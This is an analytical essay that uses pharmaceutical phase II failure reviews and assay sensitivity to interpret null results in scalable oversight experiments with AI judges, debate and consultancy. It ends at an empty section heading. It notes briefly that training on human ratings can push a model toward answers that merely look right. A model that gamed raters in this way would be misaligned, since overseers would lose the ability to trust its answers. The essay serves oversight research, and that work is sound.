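# What drug-trial failure analysis can teach about null results in AI oversight experiments

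## Null results in drug trials and in oversight experiments

A null result is a finding of no clear difference between the method under test and its comparison. Drug developers get null results often and have learned to distinguish idea failures, where the biological idea was wrong, from implementation failures, where the idea may have been sound but the dose, the patients or the trial kept it from being properly tested. AI safety researchers face the same ambiguity when they test scalable oversight methods, which aim to let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, reliably judge the work of a stronger AI system.

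### Why phase II matters

Developers usually test a new drug in people in three phases. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) describes phase I as a test of safety, phase II as a test of efficacy for a given disease, and phase III as a test of efficacy in larger populations and against alternative treatments. Phase II is therefore the first stage meant mainly to test whether the drug works in patients, usually at modest scale. Phase III trials mostly confirm the result for regulators. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates this function, validation, from a second one, learning about the disease and the compound. Developers can still learn from a disappointing phase II trial, but only if they can work out why it disappointed.

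Zhu (2021), in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, calls phase II the "killing ground" for new drugs. The supporting figure comes from an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes at 1,103 companies between 2006 and 2015. Only 30.7% of phase II candidates went on to phase III, the lowest rate of any stage, while 63.2% of phase I candidates went on to phase II. At these rates, of every 100 drugs that enter phase I, about 37 stop there and about 44 stop in phase II.

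The 30.7% figure depends heavily on the counting method. Wong and colleagues got 58.3% with data from 2000 to 2015. They tracked each pairing of a drug with a disease, and where they found a phase I and a phase III trial but no phase II, they assumed that phase II had succeeded. Earlier studies included only observed transitions. When Wong and colleagues applied that older method to their own data, the rate fell to 38.2%, so the counting method accounts for most of the gap between 30.7% and 58.3%. Under their preferred method, phase II still has the lowest success rate of any stage, but by less than a percentage point.

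Both methods also count a drug as a success when its developer takes it into the next phase, but a company's decision to continue doesn't show that the drug works.

Zhu's own field shows that a run of failed trials can be hard to interpret. By 2021 regulators had approved no drug for the cognitive problems that come with schizophrenia, and Zhu gives several reasons. Scientists understand the biology poorly, so developers may be aiming at the wrong target (the molecule a drug should act on). Many trials enrolled too few patients to detect a moderate effect, or treated them for eight weeks or less. In a review of 87 trials, only 10 required patients to have an objectively measured cognitive deficit, so many participants may have had little room to improve. Roughly half of schizophrenia patients stop taking their medication within a year. Any of these problems could produce a null result, and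 all but a wrong target could do so even if the drug works.

### The basic oversight experiment

Developers train today's AI models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the kinds of answer they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human rater could reliably check for safety or for whether it follows instructions. If raters reward whatever looks right, training will push the model towards answers that look right, whether or not they are.

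Nobody can score a supervisor on questions that nobody can answer, so researchers use questions whose answers they know but the supervisor doesn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large and fairly typical experiment of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two options, one right and one wrong. A weaker large language model (LLM) acted as the judge, which had to choose the correct option. A stronger model helped the judge under a protocol, a set procedure for giving assistance. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge got right, and the researchers tested whether it was higher with the protocol than under a comparison condition.

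The gap between judge and helper can be one of information or ability. In some of the tasks, only the stronger model could read the article the question was based on. In others, both models had the same information and differed only in ability, for example at mathematics or logic.

Debate is the best-known protocol. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks a side. (Some versions have one AI criticise the other's answer.) Researchers hope that each debater will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge can recognise but could not have found alone.

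The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose the answer, and the AI argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues chose the assigned form to mimic a worst case of training on human feedback, where raters cannot tell right answers from wrong, but they concede that it is probably a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on judges' biases in oversight, notes that consultancy can induce automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's suggestions, and cites a critique of the assigned form as a benchmark.

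A harder comparison for debate is with a judge who answers unaided. Kenton and colleagues found that on several tasks the same debate protocol beat consultancy but roughly tied with the unaided judge, so "no benefit" means little unless the reader knows what debate was compared with. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead compared each judge's answers before and after the debate, which separates what the debate contributed from what the judge already believed.

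### Floors, ceilings and sandwiching

Judge accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge would be with no help and with full information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A model judge with no help was right 48% of the time, about chance for two options. It reached 54% with consultancy and about 76% with debate. A judge that could read the full story reached 92.5%. The wide gap between the judge with no help and the judge with the story left plenty of room for a protocol to improve accuracy.

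Sandwiching uses two groups of people as the floor and the ceiling. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed picking a task on which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get expert-quality results from the model without help from the experts, who only judge at the end how well the non-experts did.

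Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified version that used known answers in place of experts. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult, and they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. The assisted participants beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task from the results. The excluded participant scored 84% unaided on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four, and 89% on the stories, against 49%. Someone who scores that well unaided is not a non-expert, so their scores are little evidence of whether help works.

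Researchers often express results of this kind as the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a ceiling that a method closes:

$$
\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}
$$

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone, 90% with all the relevant information, and 75% with the protocol. The protocol has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. A fraction of 0 means the protocol did no better than the judge alone, and 1 means it did as well as giving the judge all the relevant information.

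Burns and colleagues introduced the measure for a somewhat different experiment, in which they compared a strong model trained on a weak model's labels with a strong model trained on correct labels. The same calculation works for judges, and it gives roughly 62% for Khan and colleagues' model judge.

The measure magnifies noise when the gap is small, which matters for null results. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the same strong model with two weak supervisors on a set of science questions. With the weaker supervisor, the gap to the ceiling was 28.7 points, so one point of accuracy moved the measure by about 3.5 percentage points. With the better supervisor, the gap was only 9.6 points, and one point of accuracy moved the measure by more than 10. The measure can also be negative. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the strong model scored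 61.0% after one training method, while its weak supervisor scored 64.9%, for a recovered gap of about −16%.

### One null result, four possible causes

Suppose a team tests whether written critiques help a small model judge answers to physics problems. Without critiques, the small model correctly accepts or rejects the proposed solutions to 140 of 200 problems (70%). On another 200 problems, where a stronger model adds a short critique of each solution, the small model is right on 142 (71%). The team reports a null result and must decide what to conclude from it.

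Critiques may not help with this sort of problem. They are assumed to work because a judge who cannot find an error can still recognise one when somebody points it out. That may be false in physics, because seeing why a step is wrong takes the same knowledge as finding it. This would be an idea failure, and the team should try something else.

But suppose the critiques were limited to 50 words. Many might have had room for the claim that a solution contained a mistake but not for showing where it was. The judge would then have received too little help, and longer critiques could have worked.

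The team may also have picked an unsuitable judge or unsuitable problems. A judge model that cannot follow algebra will not benefit from an algebraic critique, however good. Or the problems may have been mostly ones the judge had memorised or ones far beyond its ability, leaving few where advice could change its answer.

Finally, the experiment may have been too insensitive to detect a real benefit. With 200 problems in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to about 10 points better. A critique protocol that added 8 points would be very useful, and it could have produced this result.

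The scores are 70% and 71% in all of these cases, so the team cannot use them to tell which case it is in. More than one cause can also be at work. To separate the causes, the team needs other measurements, such as what the critiques contained, whether the judge's answers changed in response to them, and whether the same set-up can detect a form of help that is known to work. Drug developers collect equivalent measurements, and Pfizer, for example, has used them to sort its own phase II failures.

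### Carrying the comparison over

AI researchers have borrowed from clinical trials before. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) maps the development of AI tools for cybersecurity onto the stages of a vaccine trial. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares "model organisms" to laboratory mice with induced diseases. Researchers deliberately build these AI systems with a flaw to test safety methods on them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For studies of how much AI helps people, it refers researchers to the clinical guidelines on trial protocols, reporting and statistics.

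The closest precedent is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws 33 guidelines from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Several apply directly to null results. They advise researchers to list plausible ways a study could fail, monitor whether participants use the AI as instructed, and plan for enough statistical power. However, the guidelines cover trials that randomly give or deny people access to AI and then measure their performance. They exclude evaluations based purely on benchmarks, and therefore most experiments in which one model judges another. None of these four works offers a procedure for diagnosing why an oversight protocol showed no benefit.

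Nor do they propose the pairings below, which are a working analogy.

| Drug trial | Oversight experiment | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Protocol | A short written critique |
| Patient | Judge | The small model |
| Disease | Type of question | Physics problems with proposed solutions |
| Target | Assumed mechanism, the reason the protocol should help | A judge can recognise an error that it could not find |

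On this analogy, most published oversight experiments resemble phase II trials because they are early, modest-scale tests of whether a method works at all. The analogy is imperfect. A patient has a disease, but a question is difficult only for a particular judge, so the second and third rows are harder to separate in an oversight experiment than in a clinic. Experimenters can also give the same question to fresh copies of a model with and without help, which is impossible with a patient. The largest difference is probably in the first row. In a debate, one of the two AI systems is instructed to argue for the wrong answer, so a longer debate gives the judge both more help and more misleading argument.

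## How Pfizer and AstraZeneca sorted their failures

Between 2005 and 2009, 44 of Pfizer's drug programmes reached a phase II decision, and ten went on to phase III. Pfizer's researchers later reviewed all 44 and found that most of the failures were for lack of efficacy. That finding alone doesn't identify the cause any more than the 71% in the critique example does, so they also asked whether each trial had tested the drug's mechanism, and in 43% of cases they could not tell.

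### The three pillars

A drug tests an idea about a disease only if it gets to the right part of the body, attaches to its target and changes what the target does. In the 2012 review, the Pfizer team called evidence on these points the "three pillars of survival", meaning the survival of the drug candidate. Zhu explains how a developer could collect this evidence for a drug meant to improve thinking in people with schizophrenia.

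The first pillar is exposure at the site of action. Free drug (drug that isn't bound to proteins in the blood) has to reach the target at a concentration high enough to have an effect, and stay at that level for as long as the treatment requires. Developers can't routinely sample the living human brain, so for drugs that act there, they measure the concentration in spinal fluid instead. If the drug diffuses passively into the brain, they can also use its free concentration in the blood. Researchers usually get the concentration to aim for from animal studies. They find the lowest level that produces a clear effect and the level at which the effect stops growing, then adjust for differences between species.

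The second pillar is target binding. For drugs that act in the brain, the most direct evidence comes from positron emission tomography (PET). Volunteers receive a radioactive tracer that attaches to the same target as the drug, and the more of the target the drug occupies, the less tracer shows up on the scan. Such studies can be very small. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites PET work from 1992 with fewer than 15 participants, which found that antipsychotics must occupy 60–80% of one type of dopamine receptor to work.

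The third pillar is functional activity, evidence that binding changes something in the body. Zhu suggests recording the brain's electrical responses to sounds, or giving patients cognitive tests, in placebo-controlled studies lasting 10 to 14 days. The developer should decide beforehand the smallest change that would count as an effect.

A drug can have all three pillars and still do nothing for patients, as Zhu points out. But in that case the null result is informative, because the drug did what its designers intended and the patients were no better for it. (For a debate, the pillars would be evidence that the arguments reached the judge and that the judge used them.)

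### What happened to the 44 programmes

Zhu reports that eight of the 14 programmes with all three pillars advanced to phase III, while none of the 12 with no evidence or only partial evidence did. Two of the 18 programmes in between advanced.

Paul Morgan, who led the review, broke down the middle group in his slides at a 2015 conference. The slides were published alongside those of Rogge (2015) in *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*.

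| Evidence | Programmes | Tested the mechanism | Advanced to phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pillars | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Exposure and binding | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Binding and activity | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| None or partial | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The slides list 45 programmes, with 15 in the top row, but the published review lists 44, with 14 in the top row. The extra programme is probably a slip or a late change, because the slides also show that 57% of the top row advanced, which is 8 out of 14.

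The third column isn't independent of the first, because the reviewers judged whether a trial had tested the mechanism partly from the evidence they used to assign the pillars. It's therefore unsurprising that every programme in the top row had tested its mechanism and none in the bottom row had. Only the last column shows an outcome the reviewers didn't assign.

Based on the table, the 43% is almost certainly a share of all the programmes, including the successes. Unwin and colleagues describe it as a share of phase II failures, while Zhu refers only to "cases". In the slides, 20 of the 45 programmes, or 44%, did not test the mechanism. Among the 35 that stopped, the share was between 51% and 57%, depending on whether the two programmes that advanced with only exposure and binding had tested theirs.

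Kelly and West (2020) overstate the finding in a different way. In *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics*, a review of measurements for Parkinson's drugs, they write that nearly all the terminated programmes failed to test their mechanism adequately. By Morgan's counts, at least 15 of the 35 did test it, so Pfizer could learn about the biology from many of its failures, though there were also many from which it couldn't.

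Could the difference between 8 of 14 and 0 of 12 be luck? Put the two groups together and there are 26 programmes, of which eight advanced. If the pillars had nothing to do with advancing, every possible set of eight would be equally likely. Fisher's exact test counts how many of those sets fall entirely within the group of 14:

$$
\frac{\binom{14}{8}}{\binom{26}{8}} = \frac{3{,}003}{1{,}562{,}275} \approx 0.002
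$$

Luck alone would therefore produce this split about one time in 500. Counting the equally extreme split in the other direction barely changes the figure.

The middle group's 2 of 18 is clearly worse than 8 of 14 (the same test gives p of about 0.008), but it can't be distinguished from 0 of 12. If two of those 30 programmes were picked at random to advance, both would come from the larger group about 35% of the time. The data therefore favour complete evidence over incomplete evidence, but they don't show that some evidence is better than none. The 57% is also a rough estimate, since with only 14 programmes its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 82%.

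Kelly and West also report that Pfizer judged 32% of the programmes (14 of 44) positive at the meeting that reviewed the phase II evidence. Only ten advanced, so Pfizer evidently stopped some drugs that had done well enough in the trial, presumably because of side effects or poor commercial prospects.

### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca reviewed its own small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 because unusually many were failing in phase II. According to the trade publication BioPharma Dive, 59% of its drugs got through phase I, compared with 48% for the industry, but only 15% got through phase II, compared with 29%. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) attributes part of this to incentives. The company assessed teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, so teams had reason to advance any candidate that met the minimum standard. One project had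 seven back-up molecules, and all seven failed because of the same toxicity finding.

The reviewers worked through a survey of about 200 questions on each project, followed by interviews and working sessions. One question was whether there had been evidence that the drug bound adequately to its target. The company derived five factors from the answers, the "5Rs", and added culture as a sixth. It defined a good culture as one in which teams look for the truth about a project and don't just try to keep it going.

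AstraZeneca doesn't divide the factors as in the right-hand column below, but they bear on a null result in quite different ways.

| Factor | What the developer needs | Bearing on a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | A strong link between target and disease | How plausible the idea was before the trial |
| Right tissue | Enough drug where it must act, and a measurable effect there | Whether the trial tested the idea |
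| Right patients | The people most likely to respond | Whether the trial tested the idea |
| Right safety | A wide margin between helpful and harmful doses | Why a working drug may stop, or why its dose stays too low |
| Right commercial potential | An advantage over future treatments | Why a working drug may stop |

The "right tissue" factor covers much the same ground as Pfizer's pillars. The "right target" factor adds whether there was good reason to believe in the drug's mechanism, which the pillars don't cover. They can establish only that the mechanism was tested fairly.

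Morgan's slides in Rogge illustrate the framework with AZD9291, a lung cancer drug. Chemists designed it to block a growth receptor carrying the T790M mutation, which makes tumours resistant to earlier drugs, while largely sparing the normal receptor. In mice, the team linked the amount of drug in the blood to the receptor's activity, and the receptor's activity to tumour growth. An earlier compound in the series had also bound the insulin receptor, which could have raised patients' blood sugar, so the chemists made that binding about 65 times weaker. Among 157 patients whose tumours carried the mutation, 59% responded. If the drug had failed, AstraZeneca could have checked several measurements before concluding that the idea behind it was wrong.

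### What AstraZeneca found behind its efficacy failures

*Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that lack of efficacy accounted for 57% of the closures in phase IIa, the smaller and more exploratory part of phase II, and 88% in phase IIb. Krol writes that for 40% of the projects closed for lack of efficacy, the teams reported lacking either data clearly linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model.

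This 40% and Pfizer's 43% measure different things. Pfizer's figure is the share of all programmes whose trials may not have tested the mechanism, while AstraZeneca's is the share of efficacy failures in which the idea had weak support from the start. Even these 40% are not confirmed idea failures, because a weakly supported idea can still be right and some of the trials may have tested it poorly.

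The review also found that projects with stronger supporting evidence did better. *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine* reports that 73% of phase II projects whose target had some genetic link to the disease were active or successful, against 43% of the rest. In the slides collected in Rogge, the figures were 82% for projects that began phase II with a biomarker for efficacy (a measurable sign that the drug is working) and 29% for those that didn't. However, "active or successful" includes projects that were still running, some of which will have failed later.

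Starting in 2011, AstraZeneca rebuilt its research strategy around the framework. Its success rate from nominating a candidate drug to completing phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

If the framework had removed most of the implementation failures, the remaining failures should be mainly idea failures. AstraZeneca says that projects now rarely failed for safety reasons or for lack of proof that the drug had acted on its mechanism, and that the main remaining cause was an incorrect scientific hypothesis. But neither of its two papers divides the remaining failures by cause, as Deep Phenotype points out in *Sources & Evidence*, a newsletter's companion to an essay on drug discovery. The claim is the company's own interpretation, and nobody has quantified it.

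### How far to trust the reviews

Both companies sorted their projects after they knew how the projects had ended. A reviewer who knows that a drug failed will look harder for gaps in the evidence, and a team whose drug failed may remember having had doubts. More than 40% of AstraZeneca's phase IIb teams reported "low confidence" in their targets, but some of that may be hindsight. *Six decades of evidence*, which pools 36 datasets on why drugs fail in the clinic, reports that its sources attributed about 77% of failures to biology on average. It describes this figure as a synthesis of reported reasons and doesn't claim to establish what caused each failure.

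The reviewers also worked for the companies, and everyone who signed AstraZeneca's two papers was an employee and shareholder. The frameworks aren't fully independent of each other either, because Morgan, who led Pfizer's review, had moved to AstraZeneca by 2015 and was lead author on its later progress report. But a company has little to gain from reporting that it couldn't interpret nearly half of its phase II programmes, so the embarrassing findings are probably the more reliable ones.

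The rise from 4% to 19% is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and several things besides the framework could have contributed to it:

- AstraZeneca started from an unusually bad period, with a phase II success rate about half the industry's, so some recovery was likely anyway.
- Krol reports that the early pipeline became significantly smaller. A company can raise its success rate just by dropping its weakest candidates. At 4%, 100 candidates yield four drugs, and at 19%, 21 candidates yield the same four.
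- BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be the more telling test. AZD9291 itself acts on a receptor for which doctors already had several drugs.

The 19% must also largely combine the success rates of different drugs at different stages, rather than follow one set of drugs from start to finish. Deep Phenotype cites a standard model in which a candidate takes about seven and a half years to get from preclinical work to the end of phase III, so few can have gone through all of it between 2012 and 2016.

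The most serious problem with both companies' data is that scientists who understand a target well can usually measure whether a drug has engaged it, and are also more likely to be right that the target matters. In a hypothetical company, half the projects might concern well-understood targets, have good biomarkers and succeed 50% of the time, while the other half concern obscure targets, have no biomarkers and succeed 5% of the time. Biomarkers would then predict success very well, yet adding them to the obscure projects might not make any more of those projects succeed. Larger samples don't remove the problem. Kelly and West cite a study of 1,079 cancer drugs in which those developed with biomarkers succeeded 24% of the time and the others 6%, and the same explanation could account for much of that gap.

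So the reviews are fairly weak evidence that collecting the three pillars makes drugs succeed. The case for using the pillars to interpret failures is much stronger. If a drug never reached its target, we learn almost nothing from its failure about whether the target matters. That would be true even if Pfizer's programmes with all three pillars had done no better than the rest.

*A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* finds that developers had not established target engagement for most Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to the paper, the worst outcome of a phase III trial is that patients get no benefit and the trial doesn't clearly test the mechanism. Researchers then have an expensive null result and still can't decide whether to give up on the mechanism.

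Oversight researchers can apply the same reasoning, but they don't yet have the data to produce similar statistics. Pfizer could compare 44 programmes that had all ended in the same kind of decision. Oversight research has produced far fewer experiments, and these differ in their judges, questions and comparison conditions. Published experiments are also a selected group, whereas Pfizer's review included programmes that the company had abandoned. Oversight research has no equivalent of Pfizer's 43%, so a team has to judge for itself how often experiments like its own fail to test their mechanism.

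### What a null result should do to belief

That judgement can change the conclusion a good deal, and we can calculate by how much with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a team thinks a protocol has a 0.5 chance of working, and let *q* be the chance that the experiment tests it adequately. If the protocol works and the test is adequate, the team has a 0.8 chance of detecting the benefit (the experiment's power). Otherwise, the team has a 0.05 chance of getting a positive result by accident.

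A protocol that works can produce a null result in two ways. The test may have been adequate and missed the effect, or it may have been inadequate and failed to produce a false positive:

$$
P(\text{null} \mid \text{works}) = 0.20\,q + 0.95\,(1-q)
$$

A protocol that doesn't work produces a null result with probability 0.95 either way. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, the 0.5s cancel and Bayes' rule reduces to:

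$$
P(\text{works} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{P(\text{null} \mid \text{works})}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{works}) + 0.95}
$$

Pfizer's review suggests one value for *q*. If 43% of programmes may not have tested their mechanism, 57% did. The calculation then goes:

$$
P(\text{null} \mid \text{works}) = 0.20 \times 0.57 + 0.95 \times 0.43 = 0.114 + 0.4085 = 0.5225
$$

$$
P(\text{works} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{0.5225}{0.5225 + 0.95} \approx 0.35
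$$

The table adds a well-checked experiment and a careless one, with invented values of *q*.

| Chance that the test was adequate | Chance of a null result if the protocol works | Belief that it works, after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

A null result gives the team good reason to move on to another idea if the experiment was well checked, but the team learns hardly anything from the same headline result if the experiment was careless.

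A team that starts out more sceptical will end up with lower probabilities that the protocol works. But whatever the starting odds, the null result multiplies them by 0.25 in the first row, 0.55 in the second and 0.84 in the third.

The middle row also shows why it helps to sort failures. The 0.35 averages two situations that the team can't yet tell apart. If the team checks its records and confirms that the test was adequate, its belief should drop to 0.17. If it finds that the help never reached the judge, its belief should return to 0.50, and it makes sense to repair the experiment and run it again.

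With these numbers, 43% of all tests are inadequate, but they produce about 55% of null results because they rarely succeed. In Morgan's counts, inadequate tests similarly make up 44% of all programmes and between 51% and 57% of the stopped ones. The 43% must be a share of all tests rather than of failures, because the formula needs the chance that a test was adequate before anyone knows the result.

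The calculation makes two generous assumptions. It treats the adequacy of the test as unrelated to whether the idea is right, but well-understood targets tend to have good biomarkers, so the two may be related. It also assumes a power of 0.8, which is higher than the team testing physics critiques had. With 200 problems in each condition, a critique protocol that truly raised accuracy from 70% to 78% would have produced a statistically significant result only about 45% of the time. Even if the team were certain that the judge had received and used every critique, the null result should lower its belief that the protocol works only from 0.50 to 0.37.

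## Whether the experiment could have shown an effect

Even a large trial can miss a drug that works. If most patients skip their pills or would have recovered anyway, the drug and placebo groups will look much the same. Drug regulators therefore ask whether a trial had assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001).

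### Failed trials and negative trials

According to the FDA guideline, when a drug does no better than placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have distinguished a working drug from placebo. Drug researchers call a trial negative if it could have shown an effect but didn't, and failed if it could not have shown one. Positive results don't raise this problem, since a trial that found a real difference must have been able to find one.

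The guideline lists several faults that can hide a real effect. Patients may not take the drug, may belong to a group that responds poorly to it, may take other medicines that interfere, or may improve on their own, leaving no room for the drug to help further. Doctors may also enrol people who don't have the disease. Recruiting more patients of the same kind may not overcome these faults, and is expensive even when it does. Oversight experiments can go wrong in similar ways, for example if judges ignore the help or would have answered correctly without it.

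The most direct check is to add a third group of patients, who receive a drug already known to work. The results can then fall into four patterns.

| Known drug against placebo | New drug against placebo | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The new drug works |
| Better | No clear difference | Negative trial: evidence against the new drug |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | Failed trial: little learned about the new drug |
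| No clear difference | Better | The new drug works, and the trial could detect it |

In a negative trial, the known drug's success shows that the trial could detect an effect as large as that drug's, but the trial could still have missed a much smaller effect from the new drug.

The placebo group is just as necessary. If a trial compares only the new drug with the known one and finds similar results, it can't show whether both drugs worked or neither did.

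### Approved antidepressants that didn't beat placebo

A trial of St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression, had all three groups. Psychiatric News reports that the researchers randomly assigned 340 adults with major depression to eight weeks of St John's wort, placebo or sertraline, an approved antidepressant sold as Zoloft. According to *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (2002), 31.9% of the placebo patients had a full response, compared with 23.9% on St John's wort and 24.8% on sertraline. Neither treatment differed significantly from placebo.

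Without the sertraline group, this would look like good evidence against St John's wort. But sertraline did no better, so the trial was probably poor at detecting antidepressant effects. The researchers accept that low assay sensitivity may explain the result, though they add that St John's wort didn't show even a trend towards benefit. Sertraline beat placebo on a secondary measure, a rating of overall improvement, so the trial wasn't completely insensitive. Psychiatric Times' *Studies weigh antidepressants against herbs and placebos* describes an editorial's point that, without the placebo group, readers might have concluded that St John's wort was comparable to sertraline.

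A confidence interval would not have revealed the problem, because it accounts for chance but not for faults in the trial. With about 113 patients in each group, the 95% interval for sertraline's effect on full response runs from about 19 percentage points worse than placebo to about 5 points better. Taken alone, this interval rules out all but a small benefit from a drug that regulators had approved as effective.

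A null result can also be inconclusive because the confidence interval is wide. If the interval includes an effect large enough to be useful, the treatment may well have that effect. The team testing physics critiques got a result like this. Researchers should therefore decide in advance on the smallest effect that would be useful, then check whether the interval excludes it. The FDA guideline has a similar rule for trials meant to show that a new drug isn't much worse than an old one.

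Results like sertraline's are common. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) discusses an analysis of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, of which the FDA judged only 38 positive. *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* (Turner and Tramèr) attributes such failures to trials that lack assay sensitivity, and argues that the drugs do work. Ioannidis is more doubtful about the drugs. The success rate can't show which view is right, since a weak drug and an insensitive trial can both produce null results.

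If the 12 antidepressants do work, a trial of a working antidepressant has about a 49% chance of a null result. By the same calculation used for Pfizer's figures, a null result would then lower a belief of 0.50 that a drug works only to 0.34. The true chance of a null result may be higher than 49%, because regulators approve drugs only after some positive trials, so the 12 don't include drugs that worked but were unlucky in their trials.

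According to the FDA guideline, trials for several conditions, including depression, often fail to distinguish established drugs from placebo. This tends to happen in conditions where many patients improve substantially on placebo, or where the drugs have small or variable effects.

### Two debate experiments from 2022

Early experiments on debate with human judges gave null results too. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked questions about texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. They hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger one if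 that answer was wrong.

The researchers recruited 194 judges online and gave them 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. Judges saw the story alone, with both sides' quotations, or with both sides' quotations and arguments. Their accuracy depended somewhat on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting or plausible | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
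|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who had read the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it again by about 2 to 5.

The quotations served the same purpose as the known drug in a three-arm trial, although the researchers didn't describe them that way. They improved accuracy, which shows that the experiment could detect an improvement. The null result for the arguments is therefore closer to a negative trial than to a failed one. The experiment was also large. If three judges answered each of the 1,472 questions in every condition, the margin of error on a difference between conditions was about 2 points, or somewhat more because answers to the same question are related.

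The experiment tested only what arguments add to quotations. Drug developers run similar trials, in which every patient also gets a standard treatment. The FDA guideline warns that such trials generally succeed only when the two treatments work in different ways. Writers built their arguments around the quotations, so judges may have got much of the benefit from the quotations alone.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need further turns to be useful, because the two arguments were independent of each other, so neither exposed the other's flaws. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. The time limit was artificial, but pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds had shown almost no difference. The researchers didn't consider their result strong evidence against debate in general.

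Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested the missing turn later that year in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the top performers in a pilot group of 32, answered once after the arguments and again after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes each time. Every judge had quotations and could abstain. The researchers compared answers given with and without the arguments.

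Judges chose the right answer 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals, compared with 74.8% at both points without arguments. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, the final figures were 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without. Excluding abstentions, arguments had no significant effect on accuracy under either payment scheme.

The researchers suspected that the questions caused the null result. Some asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were partly defensible. The researchers thought debate might still help with highly technical tasks. Poor writing probably wasn't the cause. When the researchers checked a sample, they rated both arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

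The two-turn follow-up had no group without quotations, because the one-turn experiment had already shown that quotations help. The evidence for its assay sensitivity, or ability to detect a real effect, therefore came from the earlier experiment. The FDA guideline allows this inference only when the new trial closely resembles the old one, and the judges, the time limit and the payments had all changed. The small number of judges also made the result less precise. The two-turn experiment is therefore weaker evidence against debate than the one-turn experiment, even though it tested a fuller version of debate.

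Khan and colleagues later found a large benefit from debate on the same set of questions. But their judges couldn't open the story, while Parrish and colleagues' judges could search it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) takes this kind of contrast as a sign that some of debate's benefit comes from retrieving hidden evidence rather than from helping the judge check an answer.

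### The same debates with and without hidden text

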